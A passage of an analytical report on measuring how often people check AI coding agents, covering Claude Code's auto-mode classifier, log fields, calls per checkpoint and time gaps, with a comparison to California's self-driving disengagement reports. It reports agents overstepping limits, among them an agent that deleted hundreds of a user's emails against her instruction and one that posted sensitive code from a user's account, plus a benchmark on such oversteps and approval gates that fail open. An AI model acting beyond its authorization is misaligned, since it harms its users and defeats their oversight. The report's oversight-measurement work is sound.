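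Anthropic justified the August change partly with a test in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. That result is relevant to whether the change made users safer. The change also reduced human checkpoint density, because most routine approvals no longer involve a person.

A person can still become involved after the classifier blocks an action. The agent usually looks for a safer approach, but it may ask the user for permission instead. Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

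These thresholds count only blocks, so the number of these human checkpoints under auto mode depends on how often the classifier blocks an action rather than on how much the agent does. A run of 400 tool calls could have 19 blocks, never more than two in a row, and not trigger the return to manual approval. With no blocks, the user might see no permission prompts, however many consequential operations the classifier allowed. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May had included a block, so neither threshold could have had any effect in the rest.

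In auto mode, Claude Code also suspends users' saved rules that are broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as the Python rule, because commands matching them would otherwise skip the classifier. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Someone who switches back to manual approval for more control may therefore find that their Python commands run without review by a person or a model.

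Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The example run could easily involve such a change, and its user would have to arrange the review because the default does not guarantee it.

### Gates in software and requests in words

Users can also ask for checkpoints in plain language by telling an agent to check with them before it acts. Such a request is not a gate because it relies on the model to stop itself.

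In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected the agent OpenClaw to her email. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reproduces her instruction to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails anyway. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Yue as saying that she couldn't stop it from her phone and ran to her computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

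Yue had tested the same arrangement on a small inbox, where it worked. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent had to compress its working context to continue. The compression probably dropped her instruction, as happened in some of the file-system reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. This is not certain, however, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find but might have missed something. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and that it had violated the rule. That reply is weak evidence of what was in the model's context earlier, because her question had just brought up the rule.

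Yue was supposed to approve any deletion before it happened, but she had no checkpoint until the emails were already disappearing. Her first attempts to stop the agent failed, and she had to go to the computer to stop it. If the email software had held each deletion until she clicked a button, a lost instruction would not have mattered. Read-only access would have been safer still, because the agent could have made suggestions but not deleted anything.

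*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a test environment to measure how often agents ignore limits like this. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, started with 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. They expanded these into 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, finance and travel. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what would count as finishing, and which actions would exceed the user's authorization.

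In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum but is not authorized to post from the user's account. In one run, it posted a reply containing sensitive code and then gave the user the correct fix. This run would pass a test that checked only whether the agent solved the problem.

The researchers designed each task so that unauthorized actions were technically possible but not needed to finish it. They ran every task with each combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent frameworks, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the 24 combinations, but it was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 percent) and high (19.1 percent). It was also 19.1 percent among runs in which the agent finished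 the task, so finishing did not indicate that the agent had stayed within its authority.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than when the environment contained malicious instructions (17.6 percent). A user who trusts everything the agent will read therefore still has reason to want a gate.

The agents could ask a simulated user for permission at any time. They did so before finishing in 31.8 percent of runs, and overstepped in 14.0 percent of those, compared with 21.6 percent of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, effort and type of task. Asking may not have caused the difference, because an agent that recognizes a limit may be more likely both to ask about it and to respect it. A working gate on the forbidden action would have prevented the oversteps that still occurred in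 runs where the agent asked.

The 19.2 percent figure is not an estimate for everyday use. The researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so ordinary work may produce a lower rate. But they counted only the unauthorized actions they had specified in advance, and they limited each task to five minutes. A test that short might miss problems like Yue's, which appeared only when the job became large.

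Gates in software can fail as well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an approval queue that its author built and later audited. Missing components let scripts bypass the step that should have waited for a person. In another of the author's systems, a check was supposed to stop the agent from changing code until it had reproduced the fault. When a required program was missing, the check let the changes through, which engineers call failing open. The paper does not estimate how common such failures are, but both systems would have looked well controlled to someone reading the design.

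### What a log has to record

Computing realized density requires a log with six kinds of information about each action. Anthropic's documentation for monitoring Claude Code shows how much of this information a current product can export.

| Information | Why it matters | What Claude Code can export |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Gives the amount of work | The tool's name and an identifier for the call; the full command with an optional setting |
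| Time | Locates checkpoints and gaps | A timestamp for each event |
| Effect | Identifies consequential operations | Whether the call succeeded, with limited detail about what changed |
| Who decided | Separates people from rules and models | A label for the source of the decision |
| What they saw | Shows whether they could have recognized a problem | The requested command, with the optional setting |
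| How long they took | Gives a rough indication of attention | Time spent waiting for a decision, in optional traces |

The source of the decision is the most important field for separating realized density from designed density. In an interactive command-line session, Claude Code uses different labels for a one-time approval, a "don't ask again" approval, a refusal and a dismissed prompt. It uses a single label, "config", for later calls that match a saved rule and for calls allowed by company policy, by the permission mode, or because the tool is inherently safe. An analyst can therefore tell that no person approved a "config" call, but not which of these reasons allowed it.

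The labels mean something different in sessions that run through the Agent SDK or without an interactive interface, where both the original "don't ask again" choice and every later match are labeled "user_permanent". An analyst who treated every "user_permanent" label as a human decision could count one click as hundreds of checkpoints. Codex similarly distinguishes decisions by the user from decisions by configuration, according to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026). It also records the approval policy and sandbox mode at the start of each session, which makes it easier to compare the checkpoints written into the system with those that happened.

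In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider rules such as "this tool requires prior user approval." An auditor may find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to tell. If no entry shows whether a user approved, the auditor can't determine whether the agent complied, even if the log contains millions of events. They also point out that a log may leave out failed attempts. An agent might try to send an email, be blocked, change the wording and get approval on the second try. A record of only the final email would omit both the block and the human checkpoint.

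Good records need not slow the agent much. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and keeping a record that reveals tampering added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Yet Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that only 49 percent of organizations can audit every action, while 70 percent let agents act without human sign-off.

A two-second approval of a long script suggests that the user did not read it, but a ten-minute wait before approval does not show that they did, since they may have been away from the computer.

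Counting only permission decisions would also miss 3 of the 23 checkpoints in the example run: the plan approval, the interruption and the diff review. Claude Code can log when a user leaves plan mode, which may help locate the plan approval. The diff review may take place in a separate code-review tool with its own log. An analyst can match that log to Claude Code's by the commit identifier, which Claude Code exports only if someone turned on the optional detail before the run.

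## Counting actions between checkpoints

Inverting the density fraction, with tool calls as the measure of work, gives:

actions per checkpoint = tool calls ÷ human checkpoints

The example run has 400 tool calls and 23 checkpoints, or 17.4 calls per checkpoint. But 20 of those checkpoints are permission prompts, and an analyst who doubts that people read routine prompts might leave them out. That leaves three checkpoints, or 133 calls per checkpoint. Counting only the two interventions, the refusal and the interruption, gives 200 calls per intervention.

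| Events included | Number in the run | Tool calls per event |
|---|---|---|
| Every human checkpoint | 23 | 17.4 |
| Gates only | 21 | 19 |
| Checkpoints other than permission prompts | 3 | 133 |
| Interventions only | 2 | 200 |

All four figures describe the same run, yet the largest is more than eleven times the smallest. Anyone who publishes such a figure therefore has to list the events it includes.

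Even the lowest figure, 17.4, doesn't show the gap of more than 150 calls after minute 90. Counting only gates or only interventions also leaves a long stretch at the end of the run that no counted event closes. The user's second and last intervention came at minute 90, so dividing 400 by 2 treats the run as two stretches of work when it had three.

The average over several runs depends on how it is calculated. Suppose one run has 100 calls and 10 checkpoints, and another has 1,000 calls and 2 checkpoints. They have 10 and 500 calls per checkpoint, which average to 255. Dividing total calls by total checkpoints instead gives 1,100 ÷ 12, or about 92. The second method describes the work as a whole, and it can still be used if one run has no checkpoints, whereas the first would require dividing by zero.

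### Why a tool call is an unstable unit

Because the amount of work in a tool call varies so widely, the number of calls per checkpoint can change even when the supervision stays the same. Suppose the agent in the example had replaced 100 of its separate calls with one script that did the same work. The run would have 301 calls, or 13.1 per checkpoint. Checkpoints would seem about a third denser, although the user saw no more of the work. An agent that gets better at writing long scripts could therefore seem more closely supervised just because it makes fewer calls.

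Counting read-only calls causes the opposite distortion. Agents often make many calls just to look at files, and few people would want to approve each one. If 250 of the 400 calls only read something, leaving them out would give 150 ÷ 23, or about 6.5 calls per checkpoint.

An analyst could instead count smaller operations, such as files written or database rows changed, but this requires more detailed records than the agent's own log. Tool-call counts are most useful for comparing runs of the same agent with the same tools on similar work. The available field data rarely allow such a comparison.

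### Steps reported by developers

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed agent developers from July 28 to October 29, 2025. They received 306 valid responses and kept the 86 that described systems in production or in a pilot. Sixty respondents reported how many steps their agent takes before it needs a person. Of these agents, 68 percent took at most about ten steps, and 47 percent took fewer than five.

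The paper describes the 68 percent group as "at most 10" steps in some places and "fewer than 10" in others. The difference would matter if many developers had set their limit at exactly ten, which would be a natural choice.

It is also unclear how these steps relate to tool calls. One team the researchers interviewed had an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval. The agent always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, and it completes each part by itself. A developer might reasonably call this three steps, or count every search the agent runs and every document it opens.

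A low number of steps does not necessarily mean close supervision. In some of the systems, the agent only recommends an action for an engineer to carry out, so it may reach a person after four steps because that is all its job takes. But the interviews suggest that many limits were deliberate. Teams said they restricted steps because problems were complex, the agent's plans were unpredictable, or users could not wait long for an answer. Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows in which developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance.

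The sample limits how far these percentages apply. The researchers recruited through agent conferences, an online course and social networks, and they acknowledge that this probably skewed the sample toward people in their own professional circles. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the 68 percent figure. The survey counts each system once, whether it serves a few dozen people or a million. Developers were describing systems they had built, so their answers are closer to designed density than to realized density.

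Pan and colleagues recommend treating their results as evidence of how practitioners approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. That advice matters more now because several of the teams they interviewed were using Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, and later models can work unaided on much longer tasks.

### Human involvement in a million tool calls

For a February 2026 study, Anthropic sampled individual actions instead of systems, drawing 998,481 tool calls at random from its public API, through which customers' software sends requests to Claude models. For each call, a Claude model read the preceding instructions and conversation and judged whether a person was involved. The model found signs of a human in the loop for 73 percent of calls. The share was 87 percent on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and 67 percent on the most complex,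 such as writing a compiler.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the difference. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. The company could not test the second explanation on this data because it could not measure API users' experience.

These percentages are upper bounds on the human involvement visible in the data. When Anthropic's staff checked a sample by hand, the model was nearly always right when it classified a case as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A conversation can contain human-written text even when nobody is directing the agent. For example, an agent that moderates a website reads messages from users who have no control over it.

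Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's employees review an agent's work in another program after the API returns its response. The share of actions that someone eventually reviews could therefore be higher than 73 percent, though the share with a person directing the agent at the time is probably lower.

Neither share can be converted into actions per checkpoint. Suppose a user gives an agent a task, the agent makes 100 tool calls, and the user reads the result. The classifier might label all 100 calls as having a human in the loop, because the user's request appears in the conversation each time. The calls might get the same label if the user had approved each one separately, even though that run would have at least 100 checkpoints instead of one.

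To tell these runs apart, Anthropic would have to put the calls in order and locate the human decisions between them. It cannot do this without a reliable way to link customers' requests into runs. The sample is also made up of individual calls chosen at random, so it usually omits the calls just before and after any given one.

Sampling by call also gives long runs more weight. A run with 400 calls is 100 times as likely to contribute a sampled call as a run with four. The 73 percent figure is therefore a share of calls, and the share of runs with a person involved could be quite different. It would be higher if long runs have less human involvement, as the results for complex tasks suggest.

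### Fewer interventions per session

In late 2025, interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, as judged by a Claude model. By this measure, at least, people were not simply neglecting an agent that needed more help.

The change in actions per intervention depends on session length. If sessions averaged 100 tool calls in both months, the number rose from 18.5 to 30.3, and it rose more if sessions got longer. If sessions shrank from 100 calls to 61, it did not change. Because Anthropic's employees know the product unusually well, the same decline in interventions per session may not have occurred among its customers.

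### Approvals fall while interruptions rise

A single count of human involvement can mislead. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions.

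As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions and interrupt the agent more often, so whether supervision appears to weaken or strengthen depends on which of the two an analyst counts. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve actions one at a time and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong.

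A rough calculation of how this change could affect density assumes 100 turns, spread evenly over sessions, with one permission prompt in every turn unless the user has turned approvals off. New users would see 80 prompts and interrupt 5 times, for 85 checkpoints. Experienced users would see 60 prompts and interrupt 9 times, for 69 checkpoints. Interruptions would nearly double, but total checkpoints would fall by about a fifth. With several prompts per turn, the number of checkpoints would fall much more.

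The higher interruption rate is consistent with active monitoring but does not prove it. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of how closely users monitor the agent. The product's settings also affected the comparison. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so new users started with frequent prompts, and some later changed their settings.

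The most experienced group is also unusual. Anthropic included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025 and published the results on February 18, 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have supervised it differently from the start. Following the same people over time would separate the effect of experience from the differences between light and heavy users.

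### Who starts the stop

Some checkpoints occur because a person interrupts the agent, and others because the agent stops to ask a question. In a sample of 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Both became more frequent as tasks grew more complex, but the agent's questions increased faster. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

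Anthropic also had a Claude model group the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common groups are below, and the groups do not cover every case.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
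| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 11 percent of the agent's stops were requests for approval. Ten clarifying questions in the example run would lower the number of calls per checkpoint from 17.4 to 12.1, even though the user would not have reviewed any more commands.

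If checkpoint density includes the agent's questions, it depends on the agent's judgment about when to ask. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. An overcautious agent could have the same density as a good agent with a difficult job. Counting stops by the agent, stops by the person and stops required by the software separately would at least show which kind produced a change in density.

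"Interruption" can mean that the software interrupts the user or that the user interrupts the agent. Cursor, which makes a coding tool with a built-in agent, has an Auto-review mode in which a classifier checks some of the agent's actions. The company reports that about 7 percent of chats in this mode lead to at least one "user interruption", meaning that the software interrupts the user. Anthropic's 9 percent is the share of turns in which the user interrupts the agent.

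Cursor's figure shows how little human review may remain when software handles most requests. The classifier blocks around 4 percent of the actions it checks. It first sends the agent an explanation so that the agent can try something safer, and only some blocks reach the user. In the 7 percent figure, a chat with one interruption counts the same as a chat with twenty, so the number of actions per checkpoint cannot be calculated from it.

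### Tasks finished unaided

Another approach is to measure how often an agent finishes a task without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report, gives recent figures for coding agents at the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agent may take much more or less time than a person would.

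"Unaided" here means that the agent succeeded without anyone intervening, though someone may have been watching. It is unclear whether approving a command or answering the agent's question would count as intervening. If approvals do not count, the example run could have qualified as unaided with 22 human checkpoints, had the user approved the request they refused and never interrupted.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, gives more detail about how the company makes such estimates. An AI classifier examined tasks that researchers had given to agents for evidence of their outcomes. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could distort the results if success is easier to establish on simple tasks. The company found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved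 at least one intervention.

That finding shows how the unaided share combines two quantities:

unaided share = success rate × share of successes with no intervention

Suppose agents succeed on 60 percent of tasks and 45 percent of those successes involve no intervention. The unaided share, meaning the share of all tasks completed without intervention, is then 27 percent. If the success rate stays the same but 75 percent of successes involve no intervention, the unaided share rises to 45 percent. The agents need less help but don't finish more tasks. The unaided share could also rise because agents succeed more often, even if the same percentage of successes involve intervention.

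OpenAI used an updated method for the November comparison, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those in the September report. It also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Someone who learns that agents are good at monitoring training runs may give them more of that work, which raises the average even if the agents do not improve. Between August 1 and October 18, the estimated unaided success rate differed widely by task type, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

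The unaided share is a very coarse measure of density. A task that needed one correction counts the same as one that needed twenty or one that failed. It also doesn't count actions. Unlike actions per checkpoint, however, it accounts for whether the agent succeeded. An agent that makes 400 calls without an intervention may have done excellent work, or may have gone wrong while nobody was checking.

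Anthropic publishes the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "led", which is a different measure from the number of actions between checkpoints. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this share rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a task can qualify even if people intervened. The figure also weights each task by the human working time involved.

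In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude led this task under Anthropic's definition. Whether the task counts as unaided under OpenAI's definition depends on how the classifier treats the engineer's answer. The run had a checkpoint, a gate just before the repair would affect a working system.

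### Miles per disengagement

Regulators of self-driving cars have more than a decade of experience with a similar measure. From 2014, California required companies that tested autonomous vehicles on public roads to report disengagements every year. Miles driven per disengagement corresponds to actions per intervention. A company that drove 100,000 miles with 20 disengagements would average 5,000 miles per disengagement.

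The former rule in the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when safety required the test driver to take immediate control. For driverless vehicles, the second condition was that safety required someone to switch the technology off. Companies had to report who or what started each disengagement (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger), its cause, the type of road, and each vehicle's autonomous miles for every month.

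A disengagement is an intervention, not a checkpoint. A test driver is supposed to watch the road the whole time, even if the car travels 5,000 miles between disengagements, but an agent that makes 200 calls between interventions may have nobody watching for most of them. Companies that apply the measure to agents therefore need separate evidence that someone was supervising.

The last set of reports covered more than 9 million test miles between December 1, 2024 and November 30, 2025. When the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced them in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), it said the reports were not designed for comparing companies. Such comparisons would mislead, partly because driving a mile on an empty highway is easier than driving one in a crowded city. The reports also left out simulations, private roads, testing in other states, and vehicles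 operating under deployment permits. A company that moved its most reliable cars from testing to commercial service would therefore remove their miles from the calculation.

Companies could also differ over when safety "required" a driver to take control. A cautious company might tell its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, which would lower its miles per disengagement and make its cars look worse. Ranking companies by this figure could reward drivers for waiting longer to step in.

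The DMV has described the old requirement inconsistently. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new regulations says that companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the text of the old rule covered only detected failures and cases where safety required a takeover. If companies also interpreted the rule differently, they were counting different things. The DMV abandoned disengagement reporting because the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights."

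New regulations took effect on April 28, 2026. A company's reporting requirements now depend on its permit (DMV, *AV Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

| Permit | Regular reports | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Miles, hard braking, takeovers after a system failure | Monthly |
| Testing without a driver | Miles, hard braking, immobilized vehicles | Monthly |
| Deployment | Miles, immobilized vehicles, takeovers after a system failure | Quarterly |

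For deployed vehicles, takeover reports cover cars that still rely on a person to be ready to drive. Monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. All permit holders must also report collisions. Since July 1, police have been able to issue a notice when an autonomous vehicle appears to break a traffic law, and the company must normally send it to the DMV within 72 hours.

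Some of these events do not depend on a driver's decision to intervene. When the DMV proposed the braking reports, it defined a braking event as a loss of at least 3 meters per second of speed, with deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Two companies can apply that definition in the same way even if their drivers have very different instructions.

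California now counts human takeovers only when they respond to a malfunction or loss of performance that prevents the system from driving reliably. Precautionary takeovers no longer count, so miles per takeover measures the technology's reliability more directly than before.

A similar rule for agents would count only interventions that followed an agent's error. At least 19 percent of the interruptions that Anthropic classified had other causes: the person had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. Excluding these cases requires knowing why the person intervened, which a log label such as "refused" does not show. If the user in the example run refused a command only because they preferred to run it themselves, at most one of the run's interventions followed an error, and the figure would rise from 200 calls per intervention to 400.

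## Measuring time between checkpoints

Timestamps show where in a run the checkpoints fall, which dividing tool calls by checkpoints cannot. Counting from the start of the run, the example has 23 gaps: one of 5 minutes before the plan approval, twenty of 3 minutes each up to the last permission prompt, one of 25 minutes before the interruption, and one of 150 minutes before the diff review.

The user looked at the work every few minutes for about an hour, then only twice in the remaining three hours. The mean gap is 240 ÷ 23, or 10.4 minutes, and the median is 3 minutes. A reader given only one of these numbers could think the user looked every few minutes throughout.

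### The length-weighted gap

Suppose the agent makes a mistake at a random moment. The mistake is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, because a long gap takes up more of the run. The length-weighted gap is the average length of the gap that such a moment falls in. It takes three steps to calculate:

1. Divide each gap by the length of the run to get the chance that a random moment falls in it. For the longest gap, this is 150 ÷ 240, or 62.5 percent.
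2. Multiply each gap's length by its chance. The longest gap contributes 150 × 150 ÷ 240, or about 94 minutes.
3. Add the results for all the gaps.

Because each gap's length appears twice in the multiplication, the whole calculation reduces to:

length-weighted gap = sum of squared gaps ÷ total time

For the example run, this is (5² + 20 × 3² + 25² + 150²) ÷ 240 = 23,330 ÷ 240, or 97 minutes. A random moment falls, on average, halfway through its gap, so the next checkpoint is about 49 minutes away.

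The length-weighted gap equals the mean when all the gaps are equal, and the difference between the two grows as the gaps become more uneven. Twenty extra prompts, one in the middle of each 3-minute gap, would cut the mean from 10.4 to 5.6 minutes but leave the length-weighted gap at 97 minutes. One extra check at minute 165 would barely change the mean but would cut the length-weighted gap to 50 minutes.

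The statistic also depends on what an analyst counts as a checkpoint. If only gates count, the last 175 minutes of the run form one stretch without a checkpoint. The mean gap then rises only from 10.4 to 10.9 minutes, while the length-weighted gap rises from 97 to 128 minutes.

### Faster agents and shorter gaps

A serious weakness of clock time is that gaps shrink when agents work faster. Suppose the agent divides the last 300 tool calls, all of which come after minute 90, among five subagents working in parallel. Each subagent makes 60 calls at the original pace of two a minute, so they finish in 30 minutes instead of 150.

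| | One agent | Five subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 240 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Mean gap | 10.4 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Median gap | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Longest gap | 150 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Length-weighted gap | 97 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Tool calls in the last gap | 300 | 300 |

The length-weighted gap is now 1,730 ÷ 120, or 14 minutes, about a seventh of what it was. Yet the user saw no more of the work, and the same nine consequential operations ran unseen. The user may even be worse off, because someone who checked 40 minutes after the interruption would have found the single agent with 220 calls still to make, whereas the subagents would have finished ten minutes before the check.

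One remedy is to add up the running time of every agent. Five subagents working for 30 minutes use 150 agent-minutes, the same as one agent working for 150 minutes, so the longest gap is again 150 agent-minutes. This corrects for parallel work but not for faster models. Anthropic says a fast mode for its Claude Opus 4.6 model generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If the agent spent all its time generating text, that mode would cut the 150-minute gap to 60 minutes, though the agent would still make the same 300 calls.

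### Waiting and idle time

The effect of a faster model is usually smaller than that, because agents spend much of their time waiting. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a 14.6-hour overnight run in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of an iPhone app. The model was working for only 26 percent of that time. If the same were true of the last stretch of the example run, a model 2.5 times as fast would shorten that stretch from 150 minutes to about 127.

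Blahunka separated the kinds of time by having an analysis agent go through the transcripts and assign every second to one category. Time between a tool request and its result counted as tool time, and any other time within a turn counted as model time. Time spent waiting for a new message after an agent ended its turn counted as idle. When two tool calls overlapped, the more expensive one got the time. The analysis agent estimated that it would assign about 10 percent of the total time to the wrong category.

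A manager agent approved each plan and passed each feature from step to step, and two AI reviewers checked every change, so idle time in this run was not time spent waiting for a person. If Blahunka slept through the whole run, it was a single 14.6-hour gap between human checkpoints, despite 11 plan approvals and 22 reviews by agents. After changes to reduce the waiting, the next run produced twice as many features. If that run also lasted about a night, a gap of the same length would have contained twice as much work that no person had seen.

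Clock time also includes time spent waiting for a person, so a slow answer at a gate lengthens the gap even though the agent does no more work. If the user in the example run had spent five minutes reading each permission request, the 3-minute gaps would have grown to nearly 8 minutes, and this more careful user would have appeared to supervise less.

An analyst who wants to know how much work went unreviewed should subtract the time the agent spent waiting for the user, because it does no work then. But the waiting time still matters for actions that have already taken effect. Suppose the agent deployed a faulty service and finished at minute 200, and the user opened the diff at minute 240. Customers were using the faulty service for all of those 40 minutes.

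Many logs do not record why an agent was inactive, so analysts use a time cutoff. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) count pauses of up to 30 minutes between a model's responses as running time and exclude longer ones, which often mean that the agent is paused or waiting for its user. This cutoff is reasonable for millions of turns, but it could misclassify individual pauses. For example, it could count a 25-minute wait for an approval as running time and exclude a 45-minute run of a test suite.

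### How long agents work before they stop

Anthropic's data on Claude Code give the most direct evidence of how long agents work before they stop. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, changed much more. It rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January.

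The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models explain all of it. The company suggests that heavy users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself improved. It says the decline may have occurred because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions, and because people returning from the holidays replaced hobby projects with more narrowly defined work. Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering, describes a rebound in the same data with the release of Opus 4.6, which would suggest that the model played a larger role.

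Anthropic did not test these explanations separately. Ambitious tasks lengthen turns while faster models and subagents shorten them, and Anthropic measured only the net result. The median could therefore hold steady even if agents now get much more done in 45 seconds than before. Anthropic attributes the stability to the fact that a growing product always has many new users, who give the agent less freedom.

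A turn can also differ from a gap. If a permission prompt does not end a turn, the example run has only three turns, of 5, 85 and 150 minutes, even though the user answered 20 prompts during the second. The end of a turn becomes a checkpoint only when someone looks at the result. An agent might finish in 45 seconds, but its work might go unread until the next morning.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* gives later figures, for Claude Code use in the spring of 2026. It reports a median session of 1 minute, a 95th percentile of 8 minutes, a 99th of 27 and a 99.9th of 94. The data are proprietary to Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. The median is approximate because Jellyfish rounds to whole minutes, with a minimum of 1, but it is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds.

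These percentiles show why the median is a poor guide to where agents spend their time. Of every 1,000 sessions, the 500 shortest totaled at most 500 minutes, while the 50 longest totaled at least 657. A random minute of agent time was therefore more likely to fall in the longest 5 percent of sessions than in the shorter half.

The 94-minute figure does not show that the longest turns doubled after Anthropic's study, because Jellyfish's customers are companies, its measure includes idle time, and it sometimes treats sessions and turns as interchangeable. In a small sample of very long runs, one agent had spent more than three hours waiting for an automated build and test process, and another just checked something every 10 minutes. In Jellyfish's breakdown by model, the longest turns held steady at around 70 to 100 minutes with Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.7, they rose above 150 minutes soon after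 its release, perhaps because users were testing what the new model could do, and then settled near 90.

Jellyfish also found that in 83 percent of the longest turns, a person was active for no more than 30 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent of ordinary turns. Part of this difference comes from the length of the turns, since one minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1 percent of a 94-minute one. The measure also does not count time a user spends watching without typing, and Jellyfish cannot tell an interruption from a message that adds context.

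### Turn duration and METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes estimates of models' time horizons, which people often confuse with running time. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model can complete with a 50 percent success rate. In February 2026, Anthropic cited METR's estimate of nearly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. At the time, the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

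The two figures measure different things. A task that takes a person five hours might take an agent 20 minutes, or all night if the tests are slow. METR's figure also describes what a model can do in a test with no human interaction and no real consequences, whereas turn durations are affected by users interrupting and agents stopping to ask questions. And a turn counts toward Anthropic's percentiles whether or not the work succeeded.

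Jellyfish Research makes this mistake when it uses METR's finding that the horizon doubles every seven months to predict how many hours agents will be able to run. A longer horizon need not mean longer gaps between checkpoints, because if models become faster as well as more capable, agents could take on much larger tasks while their turns get shorter.

Anthropic acknowledges that the figures are not directly comparable, but concludes that they suggest users give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. The comparison supports this only weakly. An agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would do about five hours of human work in 42 minutes, so the longest turns could already be close to METR's estimate. Anthropic's own staff intervened less as success rates rose, which is more relevant evidence.

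Under the heading "Agents work longer hours on harder tasks", OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports task size and running time in hours, but neither figure measures the time between checkpoints. For task size, it reports that in May 2026, 25.6 percent of sampled individual users gave Codex at least one task that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. For running time, it reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent turns a day.

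### One person, many agents

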